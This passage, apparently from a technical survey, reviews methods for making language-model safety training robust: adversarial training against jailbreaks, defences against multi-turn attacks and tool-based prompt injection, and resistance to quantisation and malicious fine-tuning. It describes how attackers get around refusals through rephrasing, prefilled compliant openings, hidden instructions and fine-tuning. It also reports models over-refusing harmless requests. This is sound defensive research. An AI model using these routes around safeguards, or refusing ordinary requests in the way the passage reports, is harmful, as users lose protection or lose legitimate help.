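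In practice, PEPO needed an ensemble of only two or three models. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best points, PEPO beat the starting Llama model on 76.1 per cent of prompts and chi-squared preference optimisation beat it on 70.7 per cent. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. Adding more members worsened the results for the two 7-billion-parameter models, because each member had less data to learn from.

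## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Even if the reward function is reliable, an attacker can choose which prompts the finished model receives. A rare failure barely affects the average loss, but an attacker needs only one and may find it just by repeating a request. If a model answers some request harmfully once in every 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 answers from Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to each of 100 harmful requests. The requests were not disguised, yet 33 of them got at least one harmful answer.

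### A worst case for every prompt

Adversarial training takes the worst case separately for each prompt. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of prompts that an attacker could make from a harmful request $x$ without changing its intent, and let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ helps with the request and 0 if not. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal as

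$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\big[h(x,y)\big] \Big].$$

Every prompt can be at its worst at once, so the set is rectangular.

Since $h$ is a verdict on finished text, it has no gradient to train on. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead use examples that pair a harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y_s$ and a harmful answer $y_h$. Their loss is

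$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta^*) - \log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x + \delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x + \delta).$$

The inner search finds the change $\delta^*$, within an allowed set $\Delta$, that makes the harmful answer most likely. The update then makes that answer less likely and the refusal more likely. The last term trains on ordinary requests from a second dataset $\mathcal{D}_u$, because without it a model can do well by refusing everything.

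This loss covers only part of the goal. The search looks only for changes that make the harmful answer more likely, so it can miss a change that does more to suppress the refusal. Each example also contains just one harmful text, although a model could word the same help in many other ways.

### Searching over vectors

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for adversarial inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can add about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens to a prompt. The earlier method R2D2 searched over real tokens during training and needed about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues search over embeddings instead, where they can follow gradients, and need only ten steps, or 20 passes in total. By their count, the whole training takes at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

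Their uncertainty set is a ball around the embedding of each token,

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \rho \text{ for every token } i\},$$

with a radius of 5 to 10 per cent of the average length of an embedding. A ball this small contains almost no text except the prompt at its centre. Two vectors of equal length lie within a tenth of that length of each other only if the angle between them is below 6 degrees. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, note that most perturbed embeddings correspond to no valid text.

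Training on these embeddings can still help against typed attacks. Like the gradient penalty in Wasserstein DPO, it makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Replacing a word is a much larger change, but it also has less effect if the model's sensitivity stays low at that distance. Nothing guarantees this outside the ball, so only experiments can show whether the training helps against real text.

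Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain in robustness when they ran the same fine-tuning on Gemma without perturbations. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated at 0.99 with the loss under optimised strings of real tokens. They also built a preference version, whose loss depends on the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer on the perturbed prompt. When they trained Phi-3-mini this way, none of the three main attacks succeeded on any of 40 harmful requests.

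Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a form of this transfer for linear transformers that solve regression problems from $N$ examples in the prompt. If an attacker can move $k$ of the examples by up to $r$, the expected error is at most of order

$$\frac{(1 + k r^2/N^2) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \rho^4} + 1,$$

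where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. A larger training radius $\rho$ lowers the bound for fixed singular values. However, the embedding matrix is itself a product of training, so its singular values may change with $\rho$, and the constant term never goes away. The theorem makes the transfer plausible but gives no estimate of its size in a real language model.

Their experiments also show how much embedding-space training can reduce answer quality. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of optimised strings from 74.6 to 7.4 per cent, but the model's win rate on ordinary instructions against an older OpenAI model fell from 91.0 to 15.8 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell less, from 91.1 to 77.1 per cent. Fu and Wang propose a penalty on the spread of the singular values, which raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 36.7 to 65.1 per cent but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from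 45.7 to 29.7 per cent. They also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight in these runs, which alone could explain some of the recovery.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations between a model's layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that inner layers represent more abstract features, so attacks there might reach the mechanisms behind a harmful behaviour and not just its wording. They perturb four layers at once, each with its own radius, and only at the prompt's token positions. On Llama3-8B, combining this method with embedding perturbations reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the opening words of a compliant answer from 48.8 to 6.8 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for refusal training alone. Training did much worse under some attacks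 when the perturbations only pushed the model away from good answers, without aiming at a particular harmful one.

Even these less intensive searches take up much of the computation used in training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step latent search uses about two thirds of it. Working with classifiers, they ran the search on a pruned copy of the model and trained only a small add-on module. This reduced computation per step by 29.6 per cent but made the models moderately less robust.

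### Two ways to miss an attack

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and R2D2's had learned to refuse blunt commands, because most of the harmful requests in the training data were phrased that way. R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. It also refused blunt harmful requests and complied with polite ones. The polite version of a request lies outside a small ball around the blunt version.

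Hu and colleagues trace such failures to a gap between the training prompts and the prompts that people could write. Let $R$ be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that could lead to harmful answers, $R_n$ the same average over the $n$ training prompts, and $\hat R_n$ the value that the training search actually finds. Then

$$R - \hat R_n = \underbrace{(R - R_n)}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_n - \hat R_n)}_{\text{search error}}.$$

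A better search near each training prompt reduces only the second term. Rewriting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language contributes to the first term. Such a request may work on many models because they learned from similar text, whereas an optimised string often works only on the model it was made for.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both errors. It starts from a harmful answer and generates prompts that could naturally have led to it. Ordinary language models write from left to right and so predict answers from prompts. Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, including a prompt that comes before a given answer. They keep the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours and run embedding-space training around each:

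$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y_h \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y_h)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y_h, y_s)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_u}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

Here $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial part of the earlier loss, and the KL term keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_{\theta_0}$ on ordinary prompts. The radius is practically infinite, so only the number of search steps, 20 for Llama and 40 for Qwen, limits how far a prompt moves.

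The theory behind DAT is a short bound. Suppose that the worst-case loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and that for a typical harmful answer the diffusion model's prompts are within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the natural ones. The average of such a loss can differ between two distributions by at most $2M$ times their total variation distance. Averaging over harmful answers gives

$$|R - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

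where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on generated prompts. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the two could differ by 30 per cent of the whole range of the loss.

Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for real language, and the bound applies to the diffusion model's prompts as a whole, not to the 16 in 1,000 that were selected. The bound also concerns averages. If a style of request makes up 0.1 per cent of natural prompts and the generator never produces it, the omission adds only 0.001 to $\varepsilon$, however well the style works for an attacker.

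### Perturbation, coverage and both

The experiments separate the two errors more clearly than the theory does. Hu and colleagues trained on behaviours from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tested on 100 behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which each kind of test got a harmful answer from Llama3-8B. The last column shows how many prompts the model answered from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones.

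| Training | Optimised strings | Rewriting by another model | Random changes to the text | Repeated sampling | Generated prompts | Any test | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Perturbation only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Coverage only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

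The model trained with perturbation alone and the model trained with coverage alone are each vulnerable to at least one test on 88 per cent of behaviours. The perturbation model fails on fluent prompts unlike its training data, while the coverage model fails on prompts with scrambled letters and capitals. Only the model trained with both methods resists both kinds of prompt.

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one test attack succeeded on 93 per cent of harmful prompts after training with perturbation alone, and on 18 per cent after DAT. The share of safe prompts the model answered fell from 74.8 per cent before training to 54.4 per cent with perturbation alone and 46.4 per cent with DAT. Hu and colleagues report no coverage-only run for this model.

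Generated test prompts succeeded on 54 per cent of behaviours when the defence used one generated prompt per behaviour, and on 22 per cent when it used 16. The choice of prompts mattered as much as their number. Sixteen ineffective prompts per behaviour protected the model on only 39 per cent of behaviours, while a single effective prompt protected it on 46 per cent. But choosing prompts by their effect on the target model is itself a search for bad cases, so the improvement can't be attributed to coverage alone.

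DAT also has an advantage in this test, because the test's generated prompts come from the same diffusion method as the training prompts. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as their motivation, but none of the five tests uses either.

An earlier comparison of sets suggests the same conclusion. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on paraphrases that use a fixed list of persuasion strategies, on perturbations within a ball in embedding space, and on two combinations of these.

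| Uncertainty set | Broken by any test (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 98.8 |
| Ball around the original request | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Either a ball or a paraphrase | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Balls around paraphrases and originals | 15.0 | 74.0 |

The last set did better on both measures than the simple union above it, but its protection depended on how it was tested. Hu and colleagues tried generated prompts on a released version that had also been trained on optimised strings, and the prompts succeeded for 77 per cent of behaviours on Llama and 75 per cent on Qwen. They attribute this to training on attacks specific to one model. That explanation doesn't fit the paraphrases, which were not tailored to any model. It seems at least as likely that the list of strategies was too short.

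Reweighting the training prompts can't add missing ones either. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) applied the exponential weights of KL DPO to adversarial examples. On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate against the preference version of embedding training from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent. The gains were largest where the original method had left many examples unsolved. On Llama3-8B, one variant reduced attack success to zero, but the resulting model answered only 65 per cent of 40 simple harmless questions.

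### After the first few words

In October 2026, Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested the released DAT models and found that 44 per cent of behaviours on Qwen and 47 per cent on Llama were broken by at least one test, up from 18 and 36 per cent in the original results. Most of the increase came from rewriting by another model, which succeeded on 35 and 38 per cent of behaviours, up from 0 and 8. They point out that the results of this test depend heavily on its implementation and budget. A low attack success rate therefore shows only that a particular search failed.

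They also identified a weakness in DAT's training target, which raises the probability of one fixed refusal and lowers that of one harmful text but does not cover other ways an answer might continue. When they sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the Qwen version, 99.7 per cent were identical. When they forced that model to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly. It usually broke off or repeated itself, and complied in a minority of cases.

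Their method, adversarial self-distillation, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The model in training answers an attacked prompt $\tilde x$, while the teacher sees the plain request $x$. At every position $t$ in the answer, training reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far. If the model has begun to comply, the teacher's probabilities can steer it back towards a refusal. Should the two models' distributions over the rest of the answer differ by a divergence of $K$, their chances of eventually refusing differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. The guarantee is useful only if the teacher itself would refuse at that point, and for Llama the teacher needed an extra instruction to do so.

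The share of behaviours broken by at least one test fell to 14 per cent on Qwen and 8 per cent on Llama. Two rounds of the method on top of DAT lowered Qwen's share to 1 per cent. The method replaces the low-compute search over embeddings with training on real attacks, and makes about 228,000 attempts per round on Llama. These attacks come from the same families as the tests, including rewriting by another model, which DAT never trained on. Part of the method's lead may therefore come from training on attacks similar to the tests, although the test behaviours were new.

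### The cost to harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. In tests by Hu and colleagues, DAT reduced the share of safe prompts that Llama answered from 0.660 to 0.464. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the same two models and measured a drop nearly twice as large, from 0.800 to 0.424. With self-distillation, Llama's share was 0.440. Qwen's share fell from 0.840 to 0.312 with self-distillation, well below its 0.500 with DAT.

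The extra refusals on Qwen were concentrated on prompts with alarming words but innocent meanings. For homonyms, such as "kill" applied to a computer program, the refusal rate was 8 per cent before training, 20 per cent with DAT and 68 per cent with self-distillation. One answer called it inappropriate to end a Python process and then gave the commands to do it. This suggests that the models partly learned to refuse based on vocabulary instead of harm.

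Training on ordinary conversations limits the damage. After one round of self-distillation, Llama answered 75.6 per cent of the safe prompts if training had included such conversations and none if it had not. But everyday prompts bear little resemblance to harmful ones, so they do little to teach the model where the boundary between safe and harmful lies. For the final Llama model, Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced half of the everyday prompts with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

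Standard benchmarks hardly detect refusals of harmless requests. Llama scored 63.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before DAT and 63.9 per cent after. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually omit the chat format, so a model can score well on them even if it refuses requests in chat. The model trained with R2D2 scored about as well as the original on MMLU, but Dékány and colleagues found that it answered only 30 per cent of simple harmless requests.

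Developers can choose a different balance by varying the KL weight and the number of search steps. Hu and colleagues did this to produce versions of DAT that answered almost as many safe prompts as the original model and were about as robust to generated prompts as earlier methods.

### Unlisted harms, long conversations and tools

All of these methods begin with a list of harmful behaviours. The good results on a second list show that robustness extends to some behaviours outside the first, but people had already identified the requests on both lists as harmful. DAT generates new prompts only for existing harmful answers. Self-distillation discards any behaviour for which the teacher complies with the plain request, so training leaves out any kind of harm that the teacher does not already refuse.

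An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each of which looks innocent. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that defences for single prompts transfer poorly to such conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to list signs of manipulation before each reply, weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the whole conversation, and then answer, answer cautiously or decline. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, two of them absent from the training data, the average success rate fell from 74.9 to 14.5 per cent, compared with 31.4 per cent for the best existing defence. The model still complied with 93.3 per cent of requests on tests of over-refusal. However, the training conversations were fixed, so the method does not search for the attacks that work best against the current model.

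Models that use tools face hostile instructions hidden in web pages, emails and documents. The model should ignore these instructions and complete the user's task rather than refuse it. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model against fixed attack templates. This cut the success rate of such templates from 13.1 to 5.0 per cent, but an attacker that revised its text during the task still succeeded 31.0 per cent of the time, down from 41.3.

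Training an attacker and a defender against each other, with earlier versions of both kept as opponents, reduced that figure to 25.8 per cent. The largest drop came when the defender then learned from 5,760 demonstrations of other models completing their tasks safely, many of them under attack by the trained attackers. After this, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and the share of tasks completed safely reached 76.2 per cent, up from 39.6 for the original model. The attacker in this test could adapt its text within a task, but its weights were the same against every defender. An attacker trained specifically against the finished model might do better.

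## Weights that are changed after training

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change the model itself, while someone who can only type prompts has to attack it as the developer trained it. Many users round the weights to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Others train the model further to teach it a new task or to remove its refusals.

Papers on both problems speak of robustness to weight perturbations, but the uncertainty sets are very different. One is a small ball around the trained weights $\theta$,

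$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{ball}} = \{\theta + \epsilon : \|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho\},$$

which can represent rounding, random noise or a little extra training. The other contains every model that an attacker could produce by training from $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{attack}} = \{A(\theta) : A \text{ is a training procedure the attacker can afford}\}.$$

The attacker chooses the data, the objective and the length of the training, so the second set has no fixed radius.

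### Rounding and noise

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which changes each weight slightly. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured how this affects the safety training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also added random noise to all the weights. They assessed the model's answers to harmful requests from HarmBench in three ways: with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety classifier Llama Guard, and by searching for standard refusal phrases. The last three columns give attack success rates in per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

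| Change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7 | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |

Rounding the weights to four bits roughly doubled the first two rates, but the average score on eleven ordinary tests fell only from 67.8 to 65.3 per cent. The weakest noise raised perplexity more than rounding did, yet led to fewer harmful answers. Ordinary tests are therefore a poor guide to whether a compressed model is still safe.

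Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by contrast, had the same or slightly lower attack success rates with four-bit weights. Rounding the activations as well damaged the model so badly that its perplexity rose above 3,200. The HarmBench classifier then classed no answers as harmful, Llama Guard flagged 72 per cent, and the search for refusal phrases counted every answer as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusals. High attack success rates on badly damaged models therefore don't necessarily mean that the models give useful help with harmful requests.

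### Two gradient passes

Sharpness-aware training tries to find weights that tolerate small changes. It minimises the highest loss in the ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Nobody can search a ball with billions of dimensions. But as in Wasserstein DPO, the most damaging small change follows the gradient of the loss, here written $g$. One update therefore takes two gradient passes:

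1. Compute $g$ at the current weights and set $\epsilon = \rho\, g / \|g\|_2$.
2. Compute the gradient at $\theta + \epsilon$, then apply it to the original weights $\theta$.

Suppose the loss is the same at two minima, but its second derivative is 25 at the first and 6 at the second. Moving the weights by 0.2 raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.5$ from the first minimum and by 0.12 from the second. The ordinary training objective is the same at both minima, but sharpness-aware training favors the second because it is flatter.

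Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, approximate the worst-case loss as

$$L(\theta) + \rho\, \|g\|_2 + \frac{\rho^2}{2}\, \lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. The middle term is again a gradient penalty, this time for the weights instead of the embeddings.

### Perturbing only the safety weights

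Yang and colleagues argue that flattening the loss in every direction also restricts weights that have little to do with safety. Their method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimisation), perturbs only a small share of the weights. To choose them, they train a probe, a linear classifier that separates safe from unsafe responses using the activations of the model's last layer. Each neuron contributes a vector to the activations, and they select the 1 per cent of neurons whose vectors are most similar to the probe's direction. The first gradient pass perturbs only the weights of these neurons, and the second updates the whole model. ShaPO applies the perturbation on every fifth update and otherwise trains normally.

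In their measurements, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the neurons accounted for more than 80 per cent of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss. It is less clear that the probe detects safety itself. When Yang and colleagues listed the words closest to each probe's direction, the list for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was largely obscenities, and the list for the 8-billion-parameter model was mostly fragments of code and text.

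A flatter loss should allow larger changes to the weights. Suppose that a model stays safe as long as its loss is below a threshold $\tau$, and that training has brought the gradient to zero. A change of length $\delta$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac12 \lambda_{\max} \delta^2$, so the model stays below the threshold if

$$\delta \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - L(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}}}.$$

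Yang and colleagues measured the curvature of Llama-3-8B after different kinds of training. The last column shows the formula's result when the safety margin, $\tau - L(\theta)$, is 0.5.

| Training | Largest curvature | Tolerated change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 0.20 |
| DPO | 15.0 | 0.26 |
| Dr.DPO | 9.5 | 0.32 |
| ShaPO | 6.2 | 0.40 |

Cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles the tolerated change in the weights. But Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to high-loss comparisons, had already produced most of the reduction in curvature.

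The formula gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to. Its derivation uses the largest curvature over all the weights, but the curvatures were measured only for the selected weights, and rounding changes the others too. The numbers are also lengths of the whole change, so a change of length 0.40 spread evenly over 10 million weights moves each weight by about 0.0001. Random noise can be much larger than this without doing the same damage, because it rarely points in the worst direction. Its expected effect depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and a method can lower the largest curvature without lowering that sum much.

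### What flatness added

On Llama-3-8B, DPO had an average attack success rate of 22.9 per cent across four safety benchmarks that were not used in training, as measured by two automatic judges. The rate was 1.4 per cent for the version of ShaPO that trains only on comparisons and 0.7 per cent for the version that also uses a reward model. But Dr.DPO, which does not perturb the weights, had a rate of 2.1 per cent.

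The ablations separate the effects of these ingredients. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as scored by one of the two judges. The in-domain column uses test data from the same dataset as the training data, and the other column averages the four outside benchmarks.

| Training on Llama-3-8B | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| DPO with selective perturbation | 27.3 | 26.3 |
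| DPO with a reward model | 18.4 | 17.3 |
| DPO with both | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Dr.DPO with a reward model | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Dr.DPO with both | 1.1 | 1.3 |

On the plain DPO loss, selective perturbation lowers the out-of-domain attack success rate by only 2.5 points and slightly raises the in-domain rate. Perturbing all the weights gives an out-of-domain rate of 26.8 per cent, half a point higher than selective perturbation, but a second training run could easily reverse that order. Perturbing randomly chosen neurons gives 28.6 per cent, nearly the same as no perturbation.

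The in-domain score in the last row matches the headline score of the reward-model version, so that result comes from a Dr.DPO base and an outside reward model. Out of domain, Dr.DPO alone accounts for about 25 points of the 27.5-point gap between plain DPO and the full method. Selective perturbation then removes roughly two fifths of the few remaining failures. The headline version without a reward model can't be using plain DPO either, because it scored 2.8 per cent on the in-domain test, where plain DPO with selective perturbation scored 27.3 per cent. A Dr.DPO base would fit its results much better.

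The most favourable comparison for ShaPO comes from a weaker model, Pythia-2.8B. The average failure rate over the four outside benchmarks and both judges was 41.2 per cent for DPO, 23.9 for Dr.DPO and 7.7 for ShaPO without a reward model. Even if that version of ShaPO builds on Dr.DPO, the perturbation removed about two thirds of the failures that Dr.DPO left.

Yang and colleagues also combined ShaPO with DPO and several methods for noisy or shifted data, using Pythia and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding ShaPO raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses in every combination, although the size of the gain depended on the base method. This supports their view that a flatter loss and better handling of the data address separate weaknesses.

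When they reversed 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the training labels, both versions of ShaPO had higher win rates than DPO and its robust variants, and the reward-model version did best throughout. That version had an unusual advantage. For each comparison it computes a target probability from the reward model's scores $R$,

$$t = \sigma\big(\beta_r\,[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)]\big),$$

where $\beta_r$ sets how sharply $t$ responds to a gap in scores. It then fits the language model's own preference probability $p$ to that target by minimising $-t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$. Reversing a label swaps the two responses, which turns $t$ into $1-t$ and $p$ into $1-p$ and leaves this loss exactly as it was. The reward model had learned from the original, unreversed labels. Its success under label noise therefore says little about flat regions of the loss.

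ShaPO increased training time on Llama-3-8B from 46 minutes to 89, or to 99 with the reward model. The tests measure only the safety of responses, so they can't show whether ShaPO makes models refuse more harmless requests. Yang and colleagues did not round the weights of the finished models or add noise to them, which would have been the most direct test of the radius formula.

Liu and colleagues did run that kind of test, on a method that averages over random changes instead of looking for the worst one. After 100 ordinary steps of safety training, they took ten steps with a zeroth-order method, which estimates a direction from two evaluations of the loss $f$:

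$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v.$$

Here $v$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is the size of the trial step. The estimate needs no gradients, so these steps used about a third as much memory. In expectation, following the estimate lowers the average loss in a neighbourhood of the weights.

Ordinary safety training produced most of the reduction in answers flagged by Llama Guard. With four-bit weights and activations, it lowered the flagged share from 37.0 to 25.0 per cent, and zeroth-order steps on the most sensitive layers lowered it further to 17.7 per cent. Under the strongest weight noise, safety training lowered the share from 22.3 to 10.7 per cent, and the zeroth-order steps lowered it to 9.7 per cent. The share of answers without a refusal phrase under that noise rose slightly after the zeroth-order steps.

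In a version that adjusted all the layers, the ten steps changed perplexity by only 0.0002. The three attack success rates under the strongest weight noise did not change, but the HarmBench rate with four-bit weights fell from 9.0 to 6.7 per cent. A flatter region should have helped against both noise and rounding. Part of the improvement may be luck, because a tiny change to a weight near the boundary between two stored values can change which one it rounds to.

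### Simulating an attacker's training

A user who wants to remove a model's refusals can train it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Filters outside the model don't prevent this, since anyone who runs the model can switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

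Defences against tampering model this future training during the alignment stage. Two early ones, Vaccine and Booster, are still common points of comparison. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) describes both in the same notation.

Vaccine assumes that harmful training works by shifting the model's internal activations. It finds the small shift that most increases the loss on safe refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite that shift. This is close to latent adversarial training, but it is meant to defend against further training rather than hostile prompts.

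Booster simulates one harmful update. If $L_s$ is the loss on safe refusals and $L_h$ the loss on harmful answers, it minimises

$$L_s(\theta) + \lambda \left[ L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\, \frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|_2}\right) \right], \qquad g_h = \nabla L_h(\theta).$$

The bracketed term is the amount by which an attacker would reduce the harmful loss in one step of length $\epsilon$. For a short step, this is about $\epsilon \|g_h\|_2$, so by penalizing it Booster makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights. An attacker who starts from those weights therefore has only a small gradient to follow at first.

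The tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) method simulates a multi-step attack and updates the model so that it still resists at the end. This is closer to what an attacker does, but each update of the defence requires a new simulated training run.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen such defences and found two broad aims. Most of the defences, including Vaccine, Booster, TAR and AntiDote, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. AntiDote, a 2026 method, does this by training against weight changes produced by an adversary. The rest try to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability. CTRAP, also from 2026, simulates a step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. SEAM trains the model so that any later training towards harmful answers also worsens its performance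 on ordinary tasks.

Akram and colleagues combined Vaccine and Booster. After an attack on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the combination gave the least harmful content, as rated by OpenAI's moderation tool, while Booster alone preserved the most refusals. They tested only ten prompts with one run per setting, so the results at most weakly suggest that the two mechanisms protect different things.

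A 2026 successor, PATCHER, makes longer simulated attacks affordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a loop with two stages. The first trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 updates and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. The second makes 1,000 updates to the model itself, minimising

$$\alpha\, L_s(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_s(\theta),$$

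with $\alpha = 0.5$. The model thus learns to refuse both as it stands and after the recorded attack. Reusing one attack for many updates is much cheaper than simulating a new one each time. Fifteen rounds took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the two stages ran in parallel.

The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on one set of harmful requests after an attacker fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attacker used harmful data similar to those in PATCHER's simulations for the first column, and two different datasets for the others.

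| Training before release | Similar data | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 68.2 | 77.7 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 37.1 | 71.4 |

PATCHER did far better than the other defences when the attacker's data resembled the simulation, but it had little advantage on the third dataset. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. Refreshing the simulated attack every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered the first figure from 18.2 to 8.8 per cent, so refreshing it less often saves computation but noticeably weakens the protection. Poor settings may have hurt the other defences here, especially TAR, which did much worse than ordinary safety training.

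### Searching for the attack that works

A defence can look strong because the test attack was badly configured. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by searching over attack settings. It ran nine attacks on 21 open models, with 40 trials per model-attack pair. Most of the attacks train the model further, and one perturbs the model's internal representations during inference.

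Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully, specifically and convincingly a response meets a harmful request. They reported the most harmful result that kept the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, within 10 per cent of its value before the attack. Without this condition, the search can select a damaged model that complies with everything but is of little use to an attacker. For example, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent in one search without the condition.

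Each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests found no evidence that larger models resist these attacks better, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93.

Five of the models were publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. TAR did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the original model. Failure to follow the answer format explains 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers explain the rest.

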